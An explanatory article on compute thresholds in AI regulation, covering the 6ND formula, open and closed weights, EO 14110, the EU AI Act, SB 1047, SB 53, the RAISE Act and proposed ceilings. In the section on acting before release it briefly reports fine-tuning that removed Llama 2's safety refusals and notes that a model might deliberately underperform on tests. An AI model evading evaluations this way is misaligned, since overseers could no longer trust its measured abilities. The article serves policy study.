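# Proposed compute and training-data thresholds for controlling AI model weights, and why they were not put into practice

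## What training compute, training data and model weights are

A compute threshold is an amount of calculation, counted over the whole training of an artificial intelligence (AI) model, above which a legal duty or restriction applies. Since 2023 governments and campaigners have proposed such thresholds for the most capable general-purpose models, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. Some of the proposals would have controlled the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone with a copy can use to run it. Several thresholds have become law. Those in force in the United States and the European Union require developers to report on their models and manage the risks, but none limits where the weights may go.

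### How data becomes weights

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and an architecture, which is the fixed plan for combining them. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe training as a repeated process that exposes the model to data and adapts the parameters. The weights usually start as random values. Software splits the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts the next token. The training program measures the error in the prediction, calculates the small change to each weight that would have reduced it, and makes those changes. After trillions of tokens, the weights contain what the model has learned about grammar, facts, programming and arithmetic.

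Llama 3.1 405B, for example, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), classifies about half of that text as general knowledge, a quarter as mathematics and reasoning, 17% as code and 8% as multilingual text. Much of it came from the web, and Meta removed duplicates, adult sites and sites with a lot of personal information. Training on this text was the long first stage, called pre-training. In the second stage, post-training, Meta taught the model to follow instructions and also added safety measures.

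The finished model runs without the training text, and its weights do not include a list of the data used to train it. A rule based on training data therefore has to rely largely on the developer's records.

A model's weights are stored as a file. In a common format that uses two bytes per weight, the 405 billion weights of Meta's model take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Meta trained the model on 16,384 specialised chips, but one or two machines with such chips can run it. Anyone who has the file can therefore use the model without asking the developer, and can copy it exactly and as easily as any other file.

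The holder of the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples. Fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of the compute used in pre-training, and took about 14% in the largest case that Heim and Koessler knew of. They cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. Developers add safety measures through the same kind of training, so someone else's fine-tuning can weaken them. Some proposals cover the weights as well as the developer's conduct mainly because weights are very expensive to make but very cheap to copy and alter.

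### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps such as a multiplication or an addition. This total is different from a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. An Nvidia A100 chip can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second, so it would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed.

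Anyone who knows a language model's size and the amount of text it trained on can estimate the total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute, N the number of weights that the model uses for each token, and D the number of training tokens. The formula goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, and the 6 comes from counting the work that one token causes:

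- In the forward pass, the model computes its prediction. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations.
- In the backward pass, the training program traces the error back through the model. It has to calculate how the error depends on the weights, and also how it depends on the inputs to each layer, so that it can carry the error back to the layer before. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, gives this double calculation as the reason why the backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass, or 4N.

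Together they make 6N operations per token, or 6ND for D tokens. This estimate leaves out the operations a model uses to relate the tokens in a passage to one another, which increase with the length of the passage. The omission is small for today's large models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found a gap of about 6% between the formula and a detailed count for Llama 3.1 405B.

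For that model, training compute is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure Meta reports. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, which uses every weight for every token. Many newer models instead use a mixture of experts, in which the weights are divided into groups and a small routing component picks a few groups for each token. The other groups require no arithmetic for that token, so N counts only the active weights. A hypothetical model of this type with 2.4 trillion weights, 50 billion of them active, trained on 40 trillion tokens would use 6 × 50 billion × 40 trillion, or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

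The table sets the two beside a real mixture-of-experts model, Trinity Large, with figures from *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data.

| Model | Total weights | Weights used per token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Hypothetical mixture of experts | 2.4 trillion | 50 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 |
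| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 |

The hypothetical model has almost six times as many weights as Llama 3.1 405B but took less than a third of the compute. Of the two, a legal limit of one trillion weights would cover only the hypothetical model, while a limit of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would cover only Llama. Trinity Large is nearly the same size as Llama but took about 1/29 as much compute. A rule's wording also matters, because an official who put all 2.4 trillion of the hypothetical model's weights into the formula would calculate 5.8 × 10^26 FLOP, 48 times the correct figure.

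Developers can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours to train. At a top speed of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% use, that makes about 10^23 FLOP. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods usually agree, and differ by a factor of two at most even where analysts have to guess some of the inputs. They prefer the hardware method for regulation, partly because information from a cloud provider can help check the result without the developer having to reveal the model's design or data.

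The Commission accepts either method if the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%. This margin makes no difference for most models, but it can determine whether a model close to a threshold is counted as above it. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold for its strictest duties on general-purpose models at 10^25 FLOP. The hypothetical model above would exceed that threshold, but an estimate of 0.95 × 10^25 FLOP would fall below it and still be within the permitted error.

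Regulators and researchers agree less on which operations to include in the total. The AI Act refers to "cumulative" compute, and the Commission reads this broadly. If a developer has a model write 100 practice examples, keeps the best 10 for training and does not publish the data, the compute used to produce all 100 counts. But if a developer uses distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, the compute used to train that other model does not count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They argue that the research linking compute to performance is based on pre-training, and that regulators could hardly remeasure a model each time someone fine-tunes it.

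### Open weights, closed weights and API access

An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download. Llama 3.1 405B is an example, although Meta attached its own licence terms. The AI Act exempts some open-source models from certain duties. For a model to qualify, the Commission expects the published material to allow "access, usage, modification, and distribution" of the model.

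The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights file and sells or grants use of the model, often through an application programming interface (API), a connection over which a customer's software sends requests. A server that holds the weights runs the model and returns only the output. The developer can keep records, refuse requests, close accounts or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights permanently gives up most of this control, because it cannot recall the copies that other people have made.

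Closed weights can still cross borders. A developer may install them in a data centre abroad to serve customers there, or give them to a business partner under contract. A customer in another country can also use a model through an API without its weights ever leaving the developer's building. A government that wants to control both the movement of weights and who may use a model therefore needs a separate rule for each.

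### What a threshold can trigger

A threshold only sorts models into those above it and those below it. Laws and proposals since 2023 have attached four different consequences to exceeding a threshold.

- A report. The developer has to tell the government, or the public, that the model exists or is on its way, and often how it has tested the model. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required this above 10^26 operations.
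- A safety duty. The developer has to evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and protect the model from theft. The AI Act imposes duties of this kind above 10^25 FLOP, along with a duty to notify the Commission.
- A licence. The developer needs official permission before publishing the weights or sending them abroad.
- A ban. The law forbids training above the limit, or forbids release, and no permission is on offer.

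Only a licence or a ban restricts the weights themselves. A ban on training prevents them from being created. A reporting requirement leaves the developer free to do anything with the weights afterwards. A safety duty may require the developer to protect the weights from theft, but the developer can still choose to publish or ship them. The Commission counts the theft of a model's parameters among the serious incidents that developers must report.

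EU law also gives the Commission the stronger power to require a developer to reduce a model's risks or recall it from the market. Since August 2026, it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission would decide on such measures for a particular model, and crossing 10^25 FLOP does not trigger them. A recall would also do little about copies of an open-weight model that others had already downloaded.

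The most important licence for model weights is the export licence, a government's permission to send a controlled item to a particular country or recipient. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which items need a licence and who gets one. Export law covers software and technology, including technical knowledge, as well as physical goods. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), quotes BIS guidance that refers to "any commodity, software, or technology". Sending a controlled file over the internet can be an export. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can also count as one, which lawyers call a deemed export.

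A file of weights fits into this scheme fairly easily. API access fits less well because the customer receives answers but no file. Under the same BIS guidance, renting out computing power is not an export because the provider ships nothing to the user. The guidance dealt with cloud computing rather than AI models specifically, but the same reasoning applies to API access. In November 2026 BIS departed from this position for data centres that let Chinese companies, among others, use advanced chips. WilmerHale notes that BIS's legal authority to do so is unclear.

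BIS has tied an export licence for model weights to a compute threshold once, in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule would have imposed the first export controls on model weights, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*. It created a category, ECCN 4E091, for closed weights trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, but the category remained in the regulations until a new rule on advanced chips removed it on 19 November 2026, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) by the law firm Holland & Knight.

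## The compute thresholds proposed since 2023 and where each stands

Most of the American measures use the same threshold, 10^26 operations, which President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced on 30 October 2023. The order required reports above that threshold. Some later proposals would have required a licence or forbidden certain releases, but none of those provisions has taken effect.

### Federal reporting rules

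The order told the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", defined as a broadly useful model with at least tens of billions of weights that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Because often only testing can show whether a model fits that description, the order also set a numerical threshold, to apply until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions. Companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data (Federal Register, 2023). Training Llama 3.1 405B took a little over a third of the operations in the general threshold.

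A company above the threshold had to keep the government informed about:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected that training from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and the physical and digital security around them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm, for example by helping with biological weapons or finding software flaws to exploit.

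The order also required anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. This applied to clusters that were in a single data centre, had internal connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second, which would take about 320,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Such a cluster would pass the training threshold of 10^26 operations in less than 12 days at top speed, or in about a month at 40% of top speed. The government could have learned from these reports who was able to train a model above the training threshold before anyone did so.

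The order told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report any foreign person who rented their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The provisional test combined the two figures, 10^26 operations for the model and 10^20 operations per second for the cluster.

None of these provisions required a company to obtain permission before publishing its weights or sending them abroad.

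BIS collected the first reports through a mandatory survey, issued on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developers. In September 2024 it proposed quarterly reporting. Under the draft in the Federal Register (2024), a company would notify BIS of any training run above 10^26 operations and any large cluster, including those planned for the next six months. BIS would then send detailed questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

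The draft was more precise than the order about how to count operations. It counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as the 6ND formula does. It also defined training to include fine-tuning, whereas the order was unclear on this point, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025). But it attached the duty to a "training run", which left some doubt about models that a developer builds over several runs. For clusters, BIS raised the connection-speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre.

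BIS expected the rule to affect between zero and 15 companies and to take them a combined 5,000 hours a year. It noted that the threshold exceeded the training compute of all or virtually all models then in use. The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, and BIS never issued a final rule.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. His Executive Order 14409 of 2026 created a category of "covered frontier models". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that order expands voluntary oversight but does not require licensing or clearance before release.

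### Licensing proposals in Congress

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework that would have required developers to get a licence, not just file a report, before releasing a model above the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The licence would also have determined how widely the developer could share the model. A low-risk model might have qualified for open release, while a riskier one might have been limited to vetted customers. This would have directly controlled the publication of weights, though for domestic safety reasons rather than as an export rule. In December 2024, the four senators and Maggie Hassan introduced a similar bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review such models before deployment. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks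 later.

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme, and would bar them from deploying a model unless they do, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless it becomes law first.

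### California's SB 1047

California came closer to a legal limit on release in 2024, when its legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which combined a compute threshold with a conditional ban. The bill covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that computing cost more than $100 million. Developers would have assessed the cost themselves, using average cloud prices at the start of training. Because a model had to meet both tests, falling prices could have taken models out of the bill's scope even if they used as much computing as before. From 2027 a state agency would have set the number of operations, while the $100 million would have changed only with inflation.

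An earlier draft, from May 2024, tried to account for progress differently. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, it also covered any model likely to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The legislature removed this test from the final bill.

The bill set separate thresholds for fine-tuned models. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties for it. Below that amount of computing, the result could count as a "derivative" of the original model. The bill also classed unmodified copies and copies combined with other software as derivatives. Oddly, it included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this left out the cheap fine-tuning that most users of open weights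 do.

Before training began, the bill would have required a developer to protect the model against theft and misuse, write and publish a safety protocol, and be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown". Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would have barred the developer from making the model available if there was an unreasonable risk of such harm. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. Fines for violations that caused injury or property damage, or threatened public safety, could have reached 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for a repeat, or $10 million and $30 million for a model whose training compute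 cost $100 million.

SB 1047's duties to shut down models, secure copies and report incidents applied only to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". A company that had published its weights would not have had to switch off other people's copies. The duties before release had no such limit. The developer would have had to test what modifications by others might make possible, and to take reasonable care that derivatives would not cause critical harm. Open release would therefore have remained lawful, but the developer would have had to answer for foreseeable misuse when deciding whether to publish.

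Companies that rent out computing clusters would also have had to identify any customer who used enough computing to train a covered model, ask about the customer's purpose and be able to shut down the resources that customer was using.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, questioning in his message whether cost and computation were the right basis for regulation.

### The European Union's presumption at 10^25

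The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a tenth of the American figure of 10^26, and the duties attached to it have applied since August 2025. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above the EU threshold and no known model above the American one.

Article 51 of the EU AI Act places the strictest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those with high-impact capabilities. It presumes that a model has these capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold, and it can change the threshold through secondary legislation. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model lacks those capabilities, but must comply while the Commission considers the argument.

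Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a developer should estimate the compute before a large training run starts, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that the model will reach it. The duty to notify can therefore arise before the weights are final. A company that fine-tunes another developer's systemic-risk model takes on the developer's duties for the new version if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For an original model trained with 10^26 FLOP, that limit is about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the fixed figure in SB 1047. The EU limit is lower for models trained with less compute.

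For models above the threshold, Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The cybersecurity requirement covers the weights while the developer holds them. Developers do not need permission under the Act to publish weights or send them out of the EU, but the Act's exemptions for open-source models do not apply to models with systemic risk.

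Thresholds elsewhere have been less specific. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists a British code of practice that uses comparable but looser benchmarks and has no statutory force. In China, a group of legal scholars published a draft AI law in March 2024 with special duties for models that reach "a certain level" of compute, parameters or use, but the draft gives no number.

### The state laws in California, New York and Illinois

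A year to the day after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed a narrower law. The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but dropped the cost test. It counts the operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which closes the gap in Executive Order 14110. Someone who downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it slightly does not become a "frontier developer", because the definition depends on how much computing that person used.

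SB 53, in force since January 2026, divides developers by revenue. Any frontier developer must publish a short report when it deploys a new model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of a critical safety incident within 15 days, or warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million, counting its affiliates, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. It must publish summaries of its risk assessments and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. Only these large developers face civil penalties, of up to $1 million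 per violation.

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. That duty ends for weights the developer releases. The law also defines "deploy" to include making a model available for copying or modification, so publishing the weights triggers the transparency report. The developer may publish the weights and the report on the same day, and no official has to approve either. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 has no shutdown requirement and no ban on releasing a dangerous model.

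The threshold is also harder to update. A state department has to recommend changes to the definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature would have to pass a new law to change the number.

New York eventually adopted nearly the same rule. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with SB 1047's two-part test of 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. That version also banned deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after agreeing on changes with lawmakers. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.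 The amendment replaced the original text, including the ban, with California's definitions and most of its duties.

New York kept some stricter terms. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and sets penalties for large developers of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, though the requirement to file it resembles a licence. The developer must renew the statement every two years and whenever ownership of the model changes, but the act does not give the state power to block a sale.

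Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 and which also takes effect on 1 January 2027. The threshold is again 10^26 operations, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies the law as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The audits are annual and apply to large developers from 2028. In the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the version one chamber sent to the other, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's transparency and risk-management duties. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish the auditor's report with redactions. The duties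 on weights follow California's wording, so an auditor may examine how a company guards unreleased weights but cannot stop a release.

All three states treat the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a complete copy of a company's best model, the company would not have to report the theft on that ground alone. EU law is stricter, since the Commission's guidance counts the theft itself as a serious incident.

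### The thresholds compared

The table includes the AI Diffusion Rule for comparison.

| Instrument | Figure | What it triggers | Effect on weights | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (proposed 2021, adopted 2024) | More than 10^25 FLOP | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Developer must secure them; no permission needed to publish or transfer | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
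| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | More than 10^26 operations; clusters of 10^20 operations per second | Reports to the Commerce Department | Developer reports who holds them and how it protects them | Revoked 20 January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 (February 2024) | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million; for fine-tuning, at least 3 × 10^25 and more than $10 million | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, audits | No release where the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Vetoed 29 September 2024 |
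| Senate licensing framework and bill (April and December 2024) | More than 10^26 operations | Licence or review before release | Government could limit how widely a developer shares them | Bill lapsed January 2025 |
| BIS reporting proposal (September 2024) | More than 10^26 operations; clusters above 10^20 operations per second | Quarterly notices and answers to BIS questions | Same reports as under the executive order | Never made final |
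| California SB 53 (2025) | More than 10^26 operations | Published framework and reports, incident reports within 15 days | Framework must cover security of unreleased weights; report due on publication | In force since January 2026 |
| AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | More than 10^26 operations, closed weights only | Export licence | Licence needed to send them to many destinations | Never enforced; category removed 19 November 2026 |
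| New York RAISE Act (2025, amended 2026) | More than 10^26 operations | Published framework and reports, disclosure statement, incident reports within 72 hours | Framework must cover security of unreleased weights; new filing if ownership changes | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (September 2025) | More than 10^26 operations | Federal testing programme | No deployment without taking part | Not enacted; lapses 3 January 2027 |
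| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | More than 10^26 operations | Published framework and reports, annual independent audits from 2028 | As in California, with audits of compliance | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

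## The case for restricting models above a compute limit

A law that restricts AI models has to define which models it covers, preferably before anyone has built them. Supporters of compute thresholds argue that training compute is the best available measure for this. They disagree about what should happen above the threshold. Some want officials to examine models more closely, while others want a ceiling on training or a ban on publishing the weights.

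### Why supporters choose compute

Heim and Koessler give six reasons for basing rules on training compute. The most important, and the most disputed, is that compute correlates with risk. Models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors, and models with smaller errors tend to be more capable. A more capable model can do more damage if misused, and its failures matter more because more people rely on it. Heim and Koessler accept that each of these relationships is imprecise and call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

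Their other reasons are practical:

- Compute is cheap to measure.
- It is hard to evade. With the same training methods, a developer that cuts compute gets a weaker model. A developer could more easily make a model do badly on a particular test while keeping the ability that the test is meant to detect.
- Developers can estimate it before training. Large runs are expensive, so companies plan them carefully. A rule can therefore require strong protection for the weights from the first day of training.
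- Outsiders, such as cloud companies, can check it.
- It tracks cost, which spares small developers. In 2024, 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, assuming a low rental price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip.

The protection for small developers weakens as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys in machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the $70 million run would cost about $35 million two years later.

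They also compared compute with other measures that a law could use. The ratings below are their own first-pass judgements.

| Measure | Tracks risk | Easy to measure | Hard to evade | Available before training | Outsiders can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High |
| Number of weights | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes | High |
| Amount and quality of training data | Medium | Medium | Medium to high | Yes | Medium to high |
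| Tests of the model's abilities | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium |
| Estimates of risk | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium |

Capability tests and risk estimates address legislators' concerns more directly than compute does. But nobody can test a model before it exists, and risk estimates for such a new technology depend heavily on expert guesswork.

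### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should serve as a first filter. They compare it with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create. Regulators can use the number of users to decide which platforms to examine, though it does not prove that a platform is harmful. Similarly, a developer whose model exceeded a compute threshold would notify the government and test the model, and the results would determine which safeguards it needs.

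Heim and Koessler argue that the less precise a metric is, the milder the requirements it triggers should be, and that stricter requirements call for higher thresholds. Some precautions, such as tight security, can begin at the threshold as long as the developer may drop them if the model turns out to be safe. They would base further requirements on compute alone only where the threshold is high enough to affect just a handful of rich companies. Their example is requiring the largest cloud providers to check who their customers are.

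*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes compute thresholds from capability and risk thresholds. A compute threshold selects the models to examine. A capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, triggers extra safeguards. A risk threshold specifies how much harm is acceptable and helps to set the capability thresholds. US aviation rules, for example, allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. No one can convert 10^26 operations into such a probability, so Koessler and colleagues do not treat a compute threshold as a limit on acceptable risk. In their view, a government could require tests before a developer releases a large model, but could not justify a permanent ban by the model's compute alone.

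### Proposals for a ceiling

Other supporters want exceeding the limit to be enough to restrict a model. An open letter from March 2023, quoted in a data-centre bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's best model. The letter did not define "powerful", and later proposals used compute to make the limit more exact.

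Gladstone AI, a consultancy, published an action plan in March 2024 that the US State Department had commissioned but did not endorse. The plan recommended that Congress outlaw training models above a compute limit set by a new federal agency. The limit could, for example, be just above the compute used to train GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. Heim and Koessler put the training compute of that year's most advanced models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Developers would also need permission to train and deploy models above a second, lower threshold. Gladstone urged the government to consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison sentences for violations.

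The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published a model bill in April 2024 that would have required developers to get a federal permit for "high-concern" models, which by default were those trained with at least 10^26 operations. Developers of "medium-concern" models, trained with at least 10^24 operations but fewer than 10^26, would have had lighter duties. Officials could have changed these figures, and the bill offered a quick exemption for narrow uses such as fraud detection.

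The lowest ceiling comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that regards superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, as a threat to human survival. Their draft treaty of November 2025 would impose a worldwide ban on training above 10^24 operations and require supervision of training between 10^22 and 10^24. It would separately limit post-training to 10^23 operations. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 38 times as much compute as the main ceiling allows.

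The draft would also require owners to keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips in a monitored facility. This helps enforce the ceiling, because 16 such chips, each performing about 10^15 operations per second, would need two years at top speed to reach 10^24 operations, though they could reach the supervised range in about a week.

The treaty combines the strictest consequence with the lowest threshold, the reverse of what Heim and Koessler recommend. A filter that misses a dangerous model can be corrected later, but the treaty's drafters think the first superintelligent system could be fatal, so they accept a ban on many harmless models to get a wide safety margin.

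### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Its permanent bans depend on what a system can do, and compute appears to matter only for a temporary pause.

In their press release, carried in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. The definition in their one-page summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also includes systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks.

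The bill would also ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article, gives the first as the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists others, including the ability to deceive people or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The ban on possession would matter most for open weights, because it could apply to anyone who keeps a downloaded copy, however little compute went into the model.

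*Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, by Landes, reports that the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 operations and last until a federal review process is running. The sponsors' summary describes the pause but gives no compute figure. After the pause, developers would submit plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before development and get its approval before public deployment. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that company decision-makers who recklessly break the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

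The compute limit may matter less than the list of traits. Reason points out that the bill's sponsors describe current models as able to hack into computers and automate AI research, and both abilities are on the list. On that reading, the bill would outlaw today's leading models whether or not they exceed 10^25 operations. The bill is in committee and will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends. Casar has called for the next Congress to take up a narrower bill against AI that designs and builds better AI.

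### The argument for acting before release

A ceiling on training is meant to prevent dangers that could arise even if the developer keeps the model to itself, such as theft or loss of control. The case for restricting publication is narrower, and runs as follows:

1. Nobody can recall published weights.
2. People who hold the weights can remove the safeguards.
3. Developers and regulators may discover a dangerous ability only after release.
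4. Before release, training compute is the best available sign of which models might have such abilities.
5. The government should therefore stop developers from publishing models above a compute limit, at least until there is good evidence that they are safe.

Few people dispute the first premise, and an experiment directly supports the second. Meta had trained the 70-billion-weight version of its Llama 2 model to refuse harmful requests. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish fine-tuned it on a single chip, with a budget of less than $200, and it then refused only about 1% of the harmful requests in two standard tests.

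The argument depends most on the third premise. If tests reliably found every dangerous ability before release, a regulator could restrict only the dangerous models and would not need to restrict publication by compute. Heim and Koessler give several reasons why tests fall short. Slightly rewording a question can greatly change a model's answers, so a model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested. A company can choose tests that its model will pass, and a model might deliberately underperform. Better fine-tuning and prompting methods can also bring out abilities that nobody could have found at release.

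These weaknesses support caution, but they do not show where the limit should be, because if tests miss dangerous abilities in large models, they may also miss them in models just below the limit. The case for a compute limit therefore also depends on premise 4, whose strength depends on how closely ability still tracks compute.

The argument also supports a delay better than a permanent ban. A developer that holds back a model's weights can still publish them later, but it cannot withdraw them once they are published. Waiting gives researchers time to test the model and gives others time to prepare, for example by fixing software flaws that the model could exploit. After that, there is much less reason to hold the weights back. Heim and Koessler take a similar position, accepting precautions at a compute threshold if the developer can later show that the precautions are unnecessary.

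In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) recommend setting "good, not perfect" thresholds early, with a margin of safety, so that governments can prevent severe harm instead of responding to it. They include compute as one tool, a first measure for finding models that need more oversight.

### Keeping the limit up to date

Critics object that a fixed number ages as developers learn to get more from the same compute. Supporters mostly agree, and propose several remedies.

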